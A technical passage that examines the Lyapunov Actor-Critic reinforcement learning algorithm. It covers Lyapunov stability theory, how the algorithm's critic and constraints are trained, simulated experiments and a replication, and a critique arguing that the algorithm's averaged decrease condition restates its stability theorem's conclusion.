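# Lyapunov critics in actor-critic reinforcement learning: what their stability guarantees rest on

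## Stability, Lyapunov functions and actor-critic learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a system by trying actions and recording what follows. The resulting policy, a rule that picks an action based on the system's current state, is now usually a neural network. Good behaviour in trials does not prove that the system will settle where it should from an untested starting state. Control engineers can prove this using a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function of the system's state that keeps falling. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed in 1892 that a system settles if such a function exists.

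A Lyapunov critic is a neural network that is trained alongside the policy and is meant to serve as a Lyapunov function. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known algorithm of this kind, the Lyapunov Actor-Critic (LAC), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee*, and claimed a stability guarantee for it. Judging that claim requires knowing what conditions a Lyapunov function must satisfy and what an actor-critic algorithm computes, because the network may not be a Lyapunov function despite its name.

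### Stability and convergence

Time runs in steps, and the state s is a list of numbers that describes the system at one step, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. The policy and the system together form the closed loop. Without noise, the closed loop is a rule s' = f(s) that gives the next state from the current one. An equilibrium is a state that f leaves unchanged. States are measured relative to the target, so the target is the equilibrium s = 0.

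*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the standard definitions. The target is stable if small disturbances stay small: for every distance ε there is a distance δ such that a trajectory starting within δ of the target stays within ε of it. The target is asymptotically stable if it is stable and every trajectory that starts close enough converges to it. The region of attraction is the set of all starts from which the closed loop converges to the target. For the rule x' = x³ on the line, with the target at zero, this region is everything strictly between −1 and 1. A start at 0.9 leads to 0.729, 0.387, 0.058 and on towards zero, while a start at 1.1 leads to 1.331, 2.358 and ever larger values.

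Convergence alone does not give stability, because the state can first move far from the target, which could crash an aircraft. In a made-up system on the real line, the state doubles at each step if its distance from zero is less than 1, and otherwise jumps to zero. Every trajectory ends at zero, but one that starts at 0.001 doubles ten times and reaches 1.024 before jumping back. One that starts at one millionth makes a similar excursion a little later. So however small δ > 0 is, starting within δ of zero does not guarantee that the state stays within 0.5 of zero.

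### The theorem in discrete time

Let D be a region around the target, and let f be continuous (Bof and colleagues assume slightly more, that f changes at a bounded rate near each point). Suppose there is a continuous function L with two properties:

- L(0) = 0, and L(s) > 0 at every other state of D;
- L(f(s)) < L(s) at every state of D other than 0.

Then the target is asymptotically stable. If the second property holds only with ≤ in place of <, the target is still stable, but trajectories need not converge. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, start from the same two properties to verify neural network controllers. The second property is the pointwise decrease condition, which consists of one inequality for each state in the region.

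Without continuity, the other conditions on a Lyapunov function do not guarantee stability. In the doubling system, let L be the number of steps left before the state reaches zero. L is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls by exactly one at every step, yet the target is unstable. L is discontinuous at zero because the number of steps grows without limit as the starting state gets closer to zero.

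The rule x' = 0.5x with L = x² illustrates the theorem. The next value of L is 0.25x², so L falls by 0.75x² in one step unless x is already zero. Starting from 0.8, the state moves to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, while L falls from 0.64 to 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01. The states with L below 1 form the interval from −1 to 1, and a state in this interval stays in it because L never increases. The same holds for every interval centred on zero, however narrow, so the system is stable. Each step also quarters L, so both L and x converge to zero.

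For a general L, the intervals become sublevel sets, each containing all states where L is below a given value. Suppose a bounded sublevel set lies wholly inside D, where the decrease condition holds. From any state in the set, the next state has a lower L, so it is also in the set, and the condition applies again at every later step. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) therefore uses the largest sublevel set inside the region of interest as an inner approximation of the region of attraction. Every trajectory that starts in this set converges, though trajectories that start outside it may converge too.

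The whole sublevel set has to fit inside the region where the decrease condition holds. Consider another made-up system. Between −1 and 1, a positive x goes to −1.5x and a negative x goes to −0.4x; outside that interval the system may follow some other rule. Let L be x² on the positive side and 0.25x² on the negative side. L then falls at every state between −1 and 1 except zero. A start at 0.8 goes to −1.2, which lowers L from 0.64 to 0.36 as the condition requires, but the state has left the region. If the system has another resting point at −1.2, it will never return. The states with L below 0.64 reach down to −1.6, so that sublevel set does not fit inside the region. The set with L below 0.25 does fit, since it runs from −1 to 0.5. In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) count only the states inside their region when they form a sublevel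 set, so they also explicitly require that one step from the set lands in the region again.

A quantity can fall at every step without converging to zero, as the sequence 1, 0.75, 0.625, ... does when it approaches 0.5. Bof and colleagues use continuity to rule this out. If L levelled off above zero, the trajectory would stay in a shell of states between some inner and outer distance from the target. The one-step decrease in L is continuous and positive on that closed, bounded shell, so it has a positive minimum. L would then fall by at least that minimum at every step, and the trajectory would eventually have to leave the shell.

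The fall in L shrinks to zero at the target, which complicates checking the condition by computer. In the halving example, the fall at x = 0.001 is 0.00000075, smaller than the tolerance of one millionth in the sample code of Li and colleagues. Wu and colleagues deal with this by excluding a small ball around the target and requiring L to fall by more than a fixed amount ζ per step outside it. The state must then enter the ball within L(s₀)/ζ steps, rounded up, where s₀ is the start, because otherwise L would be negative outside the ball. For the halving rule with a ball of radius 0.1 and ζ = 0.007, the bound from a start at 0.8 is 92 steps, although the state actually enters the ball in four.

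### Systems with noise

Most systems in reinforcement learning are random: the same state and action can lead to different next states. The closed loop is then a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends on the past only through the present state. The natural replacement for the decrease condition is that the expected next value of L be lower than the present one,

E[L(s') | s] < L(s).

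Suppose each step multiplies x by either 0.1 or 1.2, with equal probability. If L = x², the expected next value of L is (0.01 + 1.44)/2 = 0.725 times its current value. L therefore falls in expectation from every nonzero state, even though each step has an even chance of raising it.

If noise keeps disturbing the system even at the target, the inequality cannot hold everywhere. Meyn and Tweedie (1993), in *Markov Chains and Stochastic Stability*, the standard textbook on the matter, work with conditions that allow for this. As Meyn and Tweedie explain with the example of a car's cruise control, stability of such a system means that speed and the other variables do not stray too far from their set values, within the limits that randomness imposes. The criterion goes back to Foster, and *Foster-type criteria for Markov chains on general spaces* puts its intuition simply: the chain tends to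 drift towards some small set of states, and does not wander too far in the one step in which it leaves that set. A common form, which *State-dependent Foster-Lyapunov criteria for subgeometric convergence of Markov chains* (2009) credits to Meyn and Tweedie, is

E[L(s') | s] ≤ βL(s) + b·1_C(s),

where L is at least 1 everywhere, β lies between 0 and 1, b is a finite constant, and 1_C(s) equals 1 if s is in the set C and 0 otherwise. Outside C the expected value of L must shrink by the factor β. Inside C it may rise, but by a limited amount.

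If the halving rule has added noise with mean zero and variance 1, and L = 1 + x², the expected next value of L is 2 + 0.25x². With β = 0.5, this exceeds βL by 1.5 − 0.25x², which is at most 1.5 and is negative once |x| is above about 2.45. So the inequality holds with b = 1.5 and with C the interval from −2.45 to 2.45. The state keeps returning to C without ever settling at a single value.

The drift condition here averages over the randomness of one step from a given state, but not over states. It is still one inequality for each s, so low values of L after steps from one part of the state space cannot make up for a violation in another.

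### Actor, critic and the machinery around them

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a different goal. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) describes it as finding a policy that maximises the expected sum of future rewards, where a reward t steps ahead has weight γᵗ. The discount γ is normally slightly below 1. Control tasks more often use a cost c, which is non-negative and zero at the target, and the policy should then keep the discounted sum of costs small. The expected value of that sum from a given state onwards is the discounted cost-to-go.

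An actor-critic algorithm trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the discounted cost-to-go from a state and an action. The algorithm adjusts the actor's parameters to lower the critic's estimate. The critic learns from transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the cost c and the next state s'. The cost-to-go from now equals the present cost plus γ times the cost-to-go from the next step, so the algorithm adjusts the critic to bring its output closer to c + γQ(s', a'), where Q is the critic's estimate and a' is an action the policy picks at s'.

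Without a discount, the cost-to-go would be an obvious candidate for a Lyapunov function because, where it is finite, it falls in expectation by exactly the present cost at each step. With a discount, it can grow instead. For example, the system x' = 1.1x diverges from every starting point except zero. With cost |x| and γ = 0.9, each discounted cost is 0.99 times the previous one, so the total is 100|x|, which is finite but grows by 10% at every step. Minimising discounted cost therefore need not stabilise the system. Han and colleagues mention an earlier stability result for discounted control, but it holds only for an optimal controller and a discount factor close enough to 1.

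Nearly every algorithm of this family uses a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which it draws random batches for training. The algorithm can train on each transition many times, and the random draws keep batches from being made up of consecutive steps, which are very similar. The buffer holds transitions from the current policy and many earlier ones, so its states do not follow the distribution that the current closed loop would produce.

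The critic is trained to match a value that depends on its own output at the next state, so every update also changes that value. To slow this change, a second copy of the critic, the target network, supplies the next-state output instead. At each update, the target network's parameters move a small fraction of the way towards the critic's.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a term that rewards the actor for high entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's choice of actions is, so that the policy keeps exploring instead of settling early on a single action. SAC acts in the system, stores the transitions in the replay buffer, and draws a batch. It then updates the critic towards its target values, updates the actor to lower the estimated cost while keeping entropy high, and moves the target network a little. LAC follows the same maximum-entropy pattern but replaces the critic with a Lyapunov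 critic.

A Lagrange multiplier turns a constraint into a weighted term in the objective. To minimise J subject to g ≤ 0, one minimises J + λg with a weight λ that is never negative, raising λ while g is positive and lowering it while the constraint holds. For example, take minimising (u − 2)² subject to u ≤ 1. At λ = 0 the minimum is at u = 2, which breaks the constraint, so λ rises until it reaches 2, where the minimum of (u − 2)² + 2(u − 1) is at u = 1. Each constraint needs its own multiplier, so a pointwise decrease condition would need one for every state.

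### Infinitely many inequalities

If we have a formula for f, a single inequality can replace infinitely many. For a linear system s' = As and a quadratic L(s) = sᵀPs, Bof and colleagues show that L falls at every state except zero exactly when the matrix AᵀPA − P is negative definite, which one short calculation can check. For the halving rule, AᵀPA − P is 0.25 − 1, which is negative.

A model-free algorithm has no formula for f, only a finite list of transitions, each of which tests whether L decreases at a single state. Without a bound on how fast f and L can vary, which grid and solver checks use, the transitions cannot rule out that L rises at states between the sampled ones. With noise, a single transition cannot show whether L decreases in expectation even at its own state. In the system that multiplies the state by 0.1 or 1.2, L rises on half of all recorded steps although its expected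 value falls everywhere. Using a neural network as L adds further difficulties, and Kushwaha and Biron list as an open problem for Lyapunov methods whether such certificates remain valid under function approximation and when the distribution of states shifts.

Han and colleagues describe a similar obstacle. Using Lyapunov's method without a model would mean verifying "infinite inequalities" from data, which they call impossible, and they say the known conditions for Markov chains have the same problem when the state space is continuous. They instead require a single inequality on the change in L averaged over a distribution of states, and an algorithm can estimate that average from samples.

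## How the Lyapunov Actor-Critic is trained and tested

LAC uses the single averaged inequality as a constraint on training. *Model Free Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantee* (Tian, 2019), a Delft master's thesis, presents an early version of the method and compares it with SAC on a pole-balancing task over 500 random seeds per setting. Wei Pan, who supervised the thesis, was later one of LAC's four authors. In the 2020 algorithm, the multiplier λ sets how strongly training pushes the actor to lower the critic's prediction.

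### The critic and its two targets

The Lyapunov critic takes a state and an action and returns

L_c(s, a) = f(s, a)ᵀ f(s, a),

where f is now a neural network with 16 outputs. The formula adds up the squares of the outputs, so L_c is never negative. Averaging L_c over the actions that the policy might take at s gives L(s), the candidate Lyapunov function.

This form guarantees only that L_c is never negative. Han and colleagues write that it ensures positive definiteness, which would also require L_c to be zero at the target and positive everywhere else. But if one output is 0.3 at the target and the others are zero, L_c is 0.09 there. All 16 outputs could also be zero at some state far from the target, which would make L_c zero there. Whether L_c is small near the target and large elsewhere depends on what the network learns to fit.

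The fitting is ordinary regression. The algorithm draws a batch of transitions from the replay buffer D and adjusts f to reduce the average of ½(L_c(s, a) − L_target(s, a))². There are two choices of target. Equation (8) in the paper uses the discounted cost-to-go,

L_target(s, a) = c + γ max L'_c(s', a'),

where L'_c is the target network and the maximum runs over the next action a'. The maximum is odd. In an algorithm that maximises rewards it would pick the best next action, but with costs it picks the most expensive one. Suppose the policy's own next action has an estimated cost-to-go of 2 and the worst available action has 10. With γ = 0.995 the target is c + 1.99 for the policy's action and c + 9.95 for the maximum. Taken literally, (8) estimates the cost of acting as badly as possible from the next step onwards, whatever the policy does. The paper calls the quantity a value function,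 and its pseudocode has no step that searches over actions, so the maximum is probably a leftover from the formula for rewards.

The other choice, equation (9), adds up the expected costs over a short horizon of N steps:

L_target(s_t, a_t) = E[c_t + c_{t+1} + … + c_{t+N}].

This target needs no discount or target network. Han and colleagues say the value function covers the whole future but is hard to estimate because of its variance and bias. The short sum gives the critic an explicit target with less bias, but its variance grows with N because costs further ahead are harder to predict. They expect the short sum to suit simple dynamics and the value function to do better on complicated systems.

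Neither target contains the condition that L_c decrease along trajectories. That condition enters training only through the actor.

### The constraints and their multipliers

The actor is a network with two hidden layers of 256 units that outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, from which the algorithm draws the action. Let a_θ(s, ε) be the action that the actor with parameters θ produces at state s from a random draw ε. Training looks for parameters that satisfy two constraints:

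E_D[L_c(s', a_θ(s', ε)) − L_c(s, a) + α3 c] ≤ 0,  (11)

−E_D[log π(a|s)] ≥ H.  (12)

Here E_D is an average over transitions from the buffer. Constraint (11) is the averaged decrease condition with a sample average in place of the exact expectation. Han and colleagues print it without "≤ 0", even in the version that *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* published in October 2020, but the theorem it is based on makes clear that "≤ 0" is meant. Constraint (12), which comes from SAC, keeps the policy's entropy above a minimum H.

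The problem as stated is to "find" a policy that meets (11) and (12). It has no cost to minimise beyond the constraints. Two multipliers, λ for the decrease and β for the entropy, combine them into one objective for the actor:

J(θ) = E_D[β(log π_θ(a_θ(s, ε)|s) + H) + λ(L_c(s', a_θ(s', ε)) − L_c(s, a) + α3 c)].  (13)

The actor's parameters move down the gradient of J while the multipliers move up. For λ the update is

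λ ← max(0, λ + δ g),

where g is the left-hand side of (11) on the current batch and δ is a learning rate. With δ = 0.0003 and g = 2, one update raises λ by 0.0006. The multiplier β follows the same rule with the entropy constraint. Han and colleagues also cap λ at 1, because large violations early in training could otherwise drive it so high that the actor takes steps of the wrong size. They report that the cap came into play only in the FetchReach task, and they read a λ that has fallen to zero as a sign that (11) holds.

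The released code differs from these formulas in some details. Staa (2024) reimplemented LAC for another Delft master's thesis, *Stability guarantees for learning based effort control in rigid robotics manipulators*, and compared the code with the paper line by line. The code starts λ at 1.0, which is also the cap, and updates the logarithm of λ instead of λ itself, so λ can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it.

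Training follows the same loop as SAC. Each round is one episode followed by M updates of the critic, the actor and both multipliers, on batches of 256 transitions. The rounds continue until (11) holds.

This stopping rule doesn't specify how many transitions to check or how long the inequality has to hold. The experiments seem to have run for a set length instead. Staa found a fixed number of training steps in the code, 100,000 for one of the gene networks, although the paper's plot for that task suggested 200,000.

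### The actor's gradient beside SAC's

Han and colleagues give the gradient of (13) as

∇J = β∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) + β∇_a log π_θ(a|s) ∇_θ a_θ(s, ε) + λ∇_a' L_c(s', a') ∇_θ a_θ(s', ε).  (14)

The first two terms concern entropy. Only the third involves cost, and it closely resembles the corresponding term in SAC. The paper does not make this comparison, but the resemblance follows from the equations in a few steps.

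The state s, action a, cost c and next state s' come from the buffer, so the terms L_c(s, a) and α3 c in the bracket after λ in (13) have zero derivative with respect to θ. The remaining term, L_c(s', a_θ(s', ε)), depends on θ only through the action the actor would now take at s'. Applying the chain rule to it gives the third term of (14).

SAC's actor, as Staa sets it out, minimises β log π(a|s) − Q(s, a), where Q predicts rewards. If Q predicts costs instead, the minus becomes a plus. The cost terms of the two gradients are then

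- LAC: λ ∇_a' L_c(s', a') ∇_θ a_θ(s', ε)
- SAC: ∇_a Q(s, a) ∇_θ a_θ(s, ε)

LAC and SAC both update the actor so that its action lowers the critic's prediction. LAC does this at the next state of each transition and SAC at the present one. This difference matters little, because within an episode every next state is the present state of the following transition. The critics differ more. SAC trains two critics, uses the more pessimistic prediction, and includes future entropy in their targets, while LAC trains a single critic on costs alone.

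The remaining difference is the weight λ on the cost, which rises and falls with the sampled constraint in LAC but is fixed at 1 in SAC. Dividing (14) by λ gives a gradient of SAC's form with entropy weight β/λ. SAC also adjusts its entropy weight during training, but only to keep the entropy near a set level.

α3 does not appear in (14), so it can influence the actor only through λ. In a made-up example, the system is s' = s + a with no noise, the policy is a = −θs, and the critic equals the cost, L_c(s, a) = c = (s + a)². With θ = 0.2, a start at s = 1 gives a = −0.2, s' = 0.8 and c = 0.64. At s' the policy picks a' = −0.16, so L_c(s', a') = 0.4096. Its derivative with respect to θ is −1.024, so gradient descent raises θ and makes the controller act more strongly. For α3 = 0.1, the left-hand side of (11) is 0.4096 − 0.64 + 0.064 = −0.1664, which satisfies the constraint and lowers λ. For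 α3 = 1 it is 0.4096, which violates the constraint and raises λ. The derivative is −1.024 in both cases, so α3 changes only the weight λ that it receives in later updates.

LAC therefore has no separate term that keeps lowering the cost. If λ reaches zero, the third term of (14) disappears, leaving only the entropy terms. How low the cost gets before that happens depends on how strict a condition α3 sets.

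The resemblance to SAC comes partly from Han and colleagues' decision to use the recorded action at s and the current actor's action only at s'. If the constraint used the current actor's action at both states, the gradient would also push the policy to raise L at s, since a higher starting value allows a larger decrease. They avoid this because raising L(s) would work against stabilisation. The actor therefore learns to lower the critic's prediction, as in SAC, rather than to increase the difference in L between one step and the next.

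### Tasks and settings

All the experiments run in simulation, on five robot tasks and two gene regulatory networks, GRN and the larger CompGRN. The paper doesn't give the episode length for the gene networks; Staa found the 400-step figure used below in the code.

| Task | Cost per step | Steps per episode | Critic's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | (x/10)² + 20(angle/20°)² | 250 | sum, N = 5 |
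| FetchReach: move an arm's gripper to a goal | distance to the goal | 200 | sum, N = 5 |
| HalfCheetah: two-legged runner | (v − 1)² | 200 | discounted, γ = 0.995 |
| Swimmer: jointed snake robot | (v − 1)² | 250 | discounted, γ = 0.995 |
| Minitaur: four-legged robot | (v − 1)² | 500 | discounted, γ = 0.995 |
| GRN: three-gene oscillator | (protein 1 − reference)² | 400 | sum, N = 5 |
| CompGRN: four-gene oscillator | (protein 1 − reference)² | 400 | sum, N = 5 |

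The constant α3 is 1.0 in every task. The actor's learning rate is 0.0001 and the critic's is 0.0003, and each update moves the target network 0.5% of the way towards the critic. The critic has two hidden layers followed by the layer of 16 outputs. The hidden layers have 64 units each in CartPole, FetchReach and Swimmer, and 256 each in the other tasks.

In the three locomotion tasks, the cost depends only on the forward speed, which should be 1 metre per second, so a robot that tumbles forwards at exactly that speed has zero cost. Even a perfect result would show only that the speed settles, not whether the body's posture does. The CartPole cost includes the cart's position and the pole's angle but neither of their speeds, so it is zero when a falling pole swings through the upright position with the cart at the centre of the track.

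The gene networks are models of the repressilator, a synthetic circuit in which each gene suppresses another and the concentrations oscillate with a period of about 150 time units. The controller uses light signals to drive gene expression and is trained to make one protein's concentration follow a sine wave with a period of 200 time units. Starting concentrations are random between 0 and 5.

### Results in simulation

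Han and colleagues trained each method ten times per task from random initial networks. Besides SAC, they tested a version of SPPO modified for these tasks. SPPO is a Lyapunov-based method for keeping safety costs below a limit. In CartPole, they also tested a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller computed from a model of the system.

LAC converged in every run, but in ordinary training it did better than SAC in only three of the seven tasks. SAC reached about the same total cost at about the same speed in CartPole, HalfCheetah, FetchReach and Swimmer. In the two gene networks, some SAC runs found no policy that could do the task, and in Minitaur both SAC and SPPO ended with worse solutions than LAC.

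To test stability more directly, they ran the trained gene-network policies from 20 random starts. All LAC trajectories converged to the reference signal, while SAC trajectories diverged in GRN and kept oscillating around the reference in CompGRN. This is good evidence that the LAC policies usually work from starts like these, but a policy that fails from 14% of starts would still succeed in all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.049).

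The robustness tests changed the system after training. The CartPole tests lengthened or shortened the pole. The GRN tests changed two kinds of gene parameter and disturbed the concentrations with noise that was absent during training. LAC's policies kept tracking with high precision, while SAC's failed in all the changed systems. The GRN policies were also tested on four new reference signals, with ten trials for each: sine waves with periods of 150 and 400, and constant levels of 8 and 16. LAC followed all of them closely. SAC missed some, including the faster sine wave, and varied more from trial to trial.

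Another set of tests applied repeated pushes, with 100 trials for each size of push. In CartPole the pushes ranged from 80 to 150 newtons against the direction of the control force, which cannot exceed 20. Performance was measured by how often the pole fell in CartPole and by the change in total cost in the other tasks. LAC did much better than SAC and LQR in CartPole and much better than SAC in GRN, and it was clearly ahead in Swimmer and Minitaur. In HalfCheetah, LAC and SAC coped equally well with small pushes, but LAC handled large ones better. There was no difference in FetchReach, which Staa plausibly attributes to the simulated arm's built-in position controller correcting disturbances before the learned policy has to deal with them.

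Before the robustness tests, Han and colleagues removed the SAC policies that had not converged. This favours SAC, so failed training runs cannot explain its poor results. However, the tests compare LAC with only a selection of SAC's policies, and Han and colleagues do not report how many remained. In GRN, where SAC often failed to train, there may have been few.

On most of the tasks, policies trained with LAC withstood pushes and changed parameters better than policies trained with SAC. The results provide much less evidence about why, because the two methods differed in more than the Lyapunov constraint, and the paper tests only one ingredient of LAC separately, the length of the horizon. According to Staa, the code performed 80 updates per 100 environment steps for LAC and 50 for SAC, started the entropy weight at 2.0 for LAC and 1.0 for SAC, and gave LAC's critic an additional layer.

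The horizon may matter more than any of these. In CartPole, Han and colleagues compared sums over N = 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps with the discounted value function. All five reached a similar cost in training. They then struck the cart once at step 100 with a force between 80 and 150 newtons, and the pole fell more often with longer horizons. LAC used N = 5 in CartPole and both gene networks, while SAC always used the discounted cost-to-go. Part of LAC's advantage in those tasks could therefore come from the short horizon, and a version of SAC with a five-step critic would have tested this. But the horizon cannot explain the whole advantage, because LAC also did better in Swimmer and Minitaur, where its critic used the discounted target.

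The experiments do not test whether the critic is a Lyapunov function. The paper reports no values of L along the test trajectories, no search for states from which L rises, and no check that L is zero at the target. The trajectories last a few hundred steps, whereas stability in mean cost concerns the limit as time goes to infinity. A policy can pass every test in the paper even if its critic violates the pointwise decrease condition at many states.

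### An independent replication

Staa rewrote LAC and SAC in a different software library and trained them on CartPole, FetchReach, GRN and CompGRN. Staa first tried the published settings in CartPole, with ten random seeds and a million environment steps per seed. The cost was as expected, but λ did not fall to zero, although the paper reports that it does. The released code uses α3 = 0.1 where the paper gives 1.0, and a horizon of 2 where the paper gives 5.

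Staa then trained LAC with α3 from 0.1 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, with five seeds per value, and kept the horizon at 5 because 2 gave worse results. In CartPole α3 made little difference to the final cost, which stayed between 29.14 and 33.82. It mattered much more in GRN, where the average cost was 723.7 at α3 = 0.1, 320.8 at 0.2, and about 135 at stricter settings. If these are totals over a full episode of 400 steps, the protein was typically off by about 1.3 units at α3 = 0.1 and by 0.6 at the stricter settings. Five more seeds gave the same pattern, and so did runs with the original code.

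The multiplier λ showed the opposite pattern, falling to zero in GRN only at α3 = 0.1 and 0.2, the two values with the worst tracking. In CompGRN it fell to zero only at 0.1, and FetchReach was the only environment where it did so at α3 = 1.0. Staa concludes that the 1.0 in the paper is probably a misprint. But correcting it to 0.1 does not reproduce the published GRN results either, because at the standard training length no value of α3 gave both a λ near zero and the low cost of the stricter settings. Longer training may resolve the discrepancy, since λ reached zero after about 200,000 steps in a longer GRN run.

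Staa suggests that some runs with a low α3 got stuck in poor local solutions. Another possible cause, based on the gradient (14), is that a lenient α3 makes the constraint easy to satisfy, so λ falls early and weakens the only pressure on the actor to reduce the cost. The GRN results fit this explanation but do not prove it, and a low α3 did no such harm in CartPole.

LAC did slightly better than SAC in GRN, CompGRN and FetchReach, while SAC learned faster in CartPole. SAC did better in the gene networks when its critic had the same additional layer as LAC's, but it still did not outperform LAC there. The differences in final cost were small overall, much as Han and colleagues had found in most of their robot tasks.

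The experiments in the thesis do not fully support its conclusion that LAC offers "significant stability improvements over SAC". Staa measured training costs and λ but did not have time to repeat the tests with pushes, changed parameters and new reference signals, which are the main evidence for LAC's robustness. The original plan was to compare the two methods on a simulated Franka Emika Panda, an arm with seven joints, by controlling the joint torques directly so that no built-in position controller could hide the differences. Staa built the software but never ran the experiment.

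## What the stability theorem assumes and proves

The stability guarantee in the title of the LAC paper rests on a theorem about an exact version of constraint (11). The theorem averages the constraint over the long-run distribution of the closed loop, whereas training estimates it from a replay buffer. The theorem assumes two inequalities, the second of which is equivalent to its conclusion.

### Definition, assumptions and statement

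Let s₁ be the starting state, ρ its distribution, and P_t the distribution of the state at step t, so that P₁ = ρ. Han and colleagues call the closed loop stable in mean cost if

lim E[c(s_t)] = 0 as t → ∞, for every start s₁ with c(s₁) ≤ b,

where b is a positive constant. If b can be arbitrarily large, the stability is global. The definition concerns only the limit. The system that doubles its state until it is at least 1 away from zero and then jumps to zero is therefore stable in mean cost, although its target is unstable.

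When the cost is the norm of the state, this is close but not identical to mean square stability, which concerns the squared norm. Han and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. But if the distance from the target at step t is t with probability 1/t² and zero otherwise, the expected distance is 1/t, which tends to zero, while the expected square stays at 1.

The theorem has two assumptions. The closed loop must be ergodic, with a unique stationary distribution q to which P_t converges. And the starting density ρ(s) must be positive at every state with c(s) ≤ b, so that every state of the starting set can be drawn (Assumption 1). Theorem 1 then states that the closed loop is stable in mean cost if there are a non-negative function L and positive constants α1, α2 and α3 such that

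α1 c(s) ≤ L(s) ≤ α2 c(s) for every s,  (1)

E_μ[E[L(s') | s] − L(s)] ≤ −α3 E_μ[c(s)].  (2)

Here μ is the limit of the average of P₁, …, P_N as N grows, and E_μ is the average over states drawn from μ. Inequality (2) is the averaged decrease condition.

In the 2020 paper, the cost is formally the expected distance from the target after the next step. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, restate the theorem as a lemma with a cost that depends on the present state. That cost is min(‖s‖², c̄), the squared distance from the target clipped at a constant c̄. The examples below also use a cost c(s) of the present state.

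Condition (1) requires L to be zero wherever the cost is zero. Han and colleagues write that the norm of the state and the value function satisfy it naturally. But the value function does not satisfy it for their own CartPole cost, which can be zero while the pole is still swinging. Later steps then have a positive cost, so the value function is positive at a state where c is zero, and no constant α2 satisfies (1).

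### The proof

Since P_t converges to q, the running averages of P₁, …, P_N converge to q as well, so μ = q. The proof writes the left side of (2) as a limit of such averages and moves the limit outside the integral, which gives

lim (1/N) Σ (E[L(s_{t+1})] − E[L(s_t)]), with t running from 1 to N.

The sum telescopes. For N = 3 it is (L₂ − L₁) + (L₃ − L₂) + (L₄ − L₃) = L₄ − L₁, where L_t is short for E[L(s_t)]. In general only the two end values remain:

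lim (1/N)(E[L(s_{N+1})] − E[L(s₁)]).

Because L is never negative, this is at least the limit of −E[L(s₁)]/N, which is zero. The left side of (2) is therefore at least zero, and (2) gives α3 E_q[c] ≤ 0. Han and colleagues equate E_q[c] with the limit of E[c(s_t)] and conclude that the expected cost tends to zero.

So far, this result covers only the average over random starts. To extend it to each start, they suppose that the expected cost from some s₁ in the starting set tends to a positive number or to infinity. Since ρ(s₁) > 0, they argue, the average over starts would then also have a positive limit, which contradicts the first part.

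### Why the averaged condition restates the conclusion

Neither the 2020 paper nor the 2026 one draws the following consequence, but it takes only two steps. If s has distribution q, then the next state s' also has distribution q, because one step leaves q unchanged. For any L with a finite average under q,

E_q[E[L(s') | s]] = E_q[L(s)],

so the left side of (2) is exactly zero. What remains is 0 ≤ −α3 E_q[c], or E_q[c] ≤ 0. As the cost is never negative, (2) holds exactly when the average cost under q is zero. By (1), the average of L is finite whenever the average cost is. If the average cost is infinite, the right side of (2) is minus infinity and the condition cannot hold as an inequality between finite numbers.

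A made-up system with two states shows the cancellation. At the target the cost is 0, and the system leaves with probability 0.1 per step. At the other state the cost is 1, and the system returns to the target with probability 0.5. In the long run it spends 5/6 of the time at the target and 1/6 away from it. Let L be zero at the target and any positive number ℓ at the other state. The expected change in L is +0.1ℓ from the target and −0.5ℓ from the other state, so the average change is

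(5/6)(0.1ℓ) − (1/6)(0.5ℓ) = 0.

Condition (2) would require 0 ≤ −α3/6, which is false for every ℓ and every α3, so no L can make this system pass, however large the network that represents it. But if the average cost under q is zero, every L that satisfies (1) passes, including L = c.

In Lyapunov's original theorem, L lets us infer behavior over the infinite future from a condition on single steps. The average in (2) already runs over the infinite future, so L is not needed for that inference. Someone who knew the exact averages could check whether the long-run average cost is zero without training a critic.

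The constant α3 drops out for the same reason, although it strongly affected the cost in Staa's runs on the gene network GRN. Tian nearly makes this point about a related algorithm, saying that the size of α3 affects whether the constraint is feasible and how well it tolerates estimation errors, but is unrelated to the stability guarantee. The same cancellation also appears in finite form in equation (39) of the 2026 paper, where Han and colleagues average the decrease condition over T steps and L appears only in the term (E[L(s_{T+1})] − E[L(s₁)])/T. With the clipped cost, L is at most α2 c̄, so this term is at most α2 c̄/T in size and vanishes as T grows. They use the equation to compute a gradient and do not connect it with the content of the theorem.

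### How much ergodicity already assumes

A theorem can be correct even if its main hypothesis is equivalent to its conclusion, but the result then depends on the remaining assumptions. The most important of these here is that P_t converges to q.

The rule x' = 1.1x illustrates this. Its only stationary distribution puts all probability on zero. The average cost under that distribution is zero, so (2) would hold with q as that distribution, yet the system diverges from every starting state except zero. The theorem does not apply because it assumes that P_t converges to q, which does not happen here. The theorem therefore assumes that the system does not diverge, which is what a stability proof is usually meant to show.

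The assumption also excludes some systems that do settle. The rule x' = x³ has a region of attraction around zero, but it also rests at −1 and 1, so its stationary distribution is not unique. Many nonlinear systems likewise have a limited region of attraction with other resting points outside it. The theorem does not apply to any of them, even though the constant b in the definition seems intended for such cases.

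In the gene-network tasks, one protein's concentration must follow a sine wave. If the controller succeeds, the concentration oscillates forever, and its distribution at time step t changes with it. P_t then has no limit unless each episode starts at a random point of the wave. The running averages can still converge, so μ may exist, but the argument's step from P_t to q fails.

In 2026 Han and colleagues required the assumption to hold only for the system, policy and starting distribution in question. This is reasonable, but one would still have to know that a trained policy's closed loop has a unique long-run distribution before using the theorem to learn whether it settles.

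### Large but increasingly rare costs

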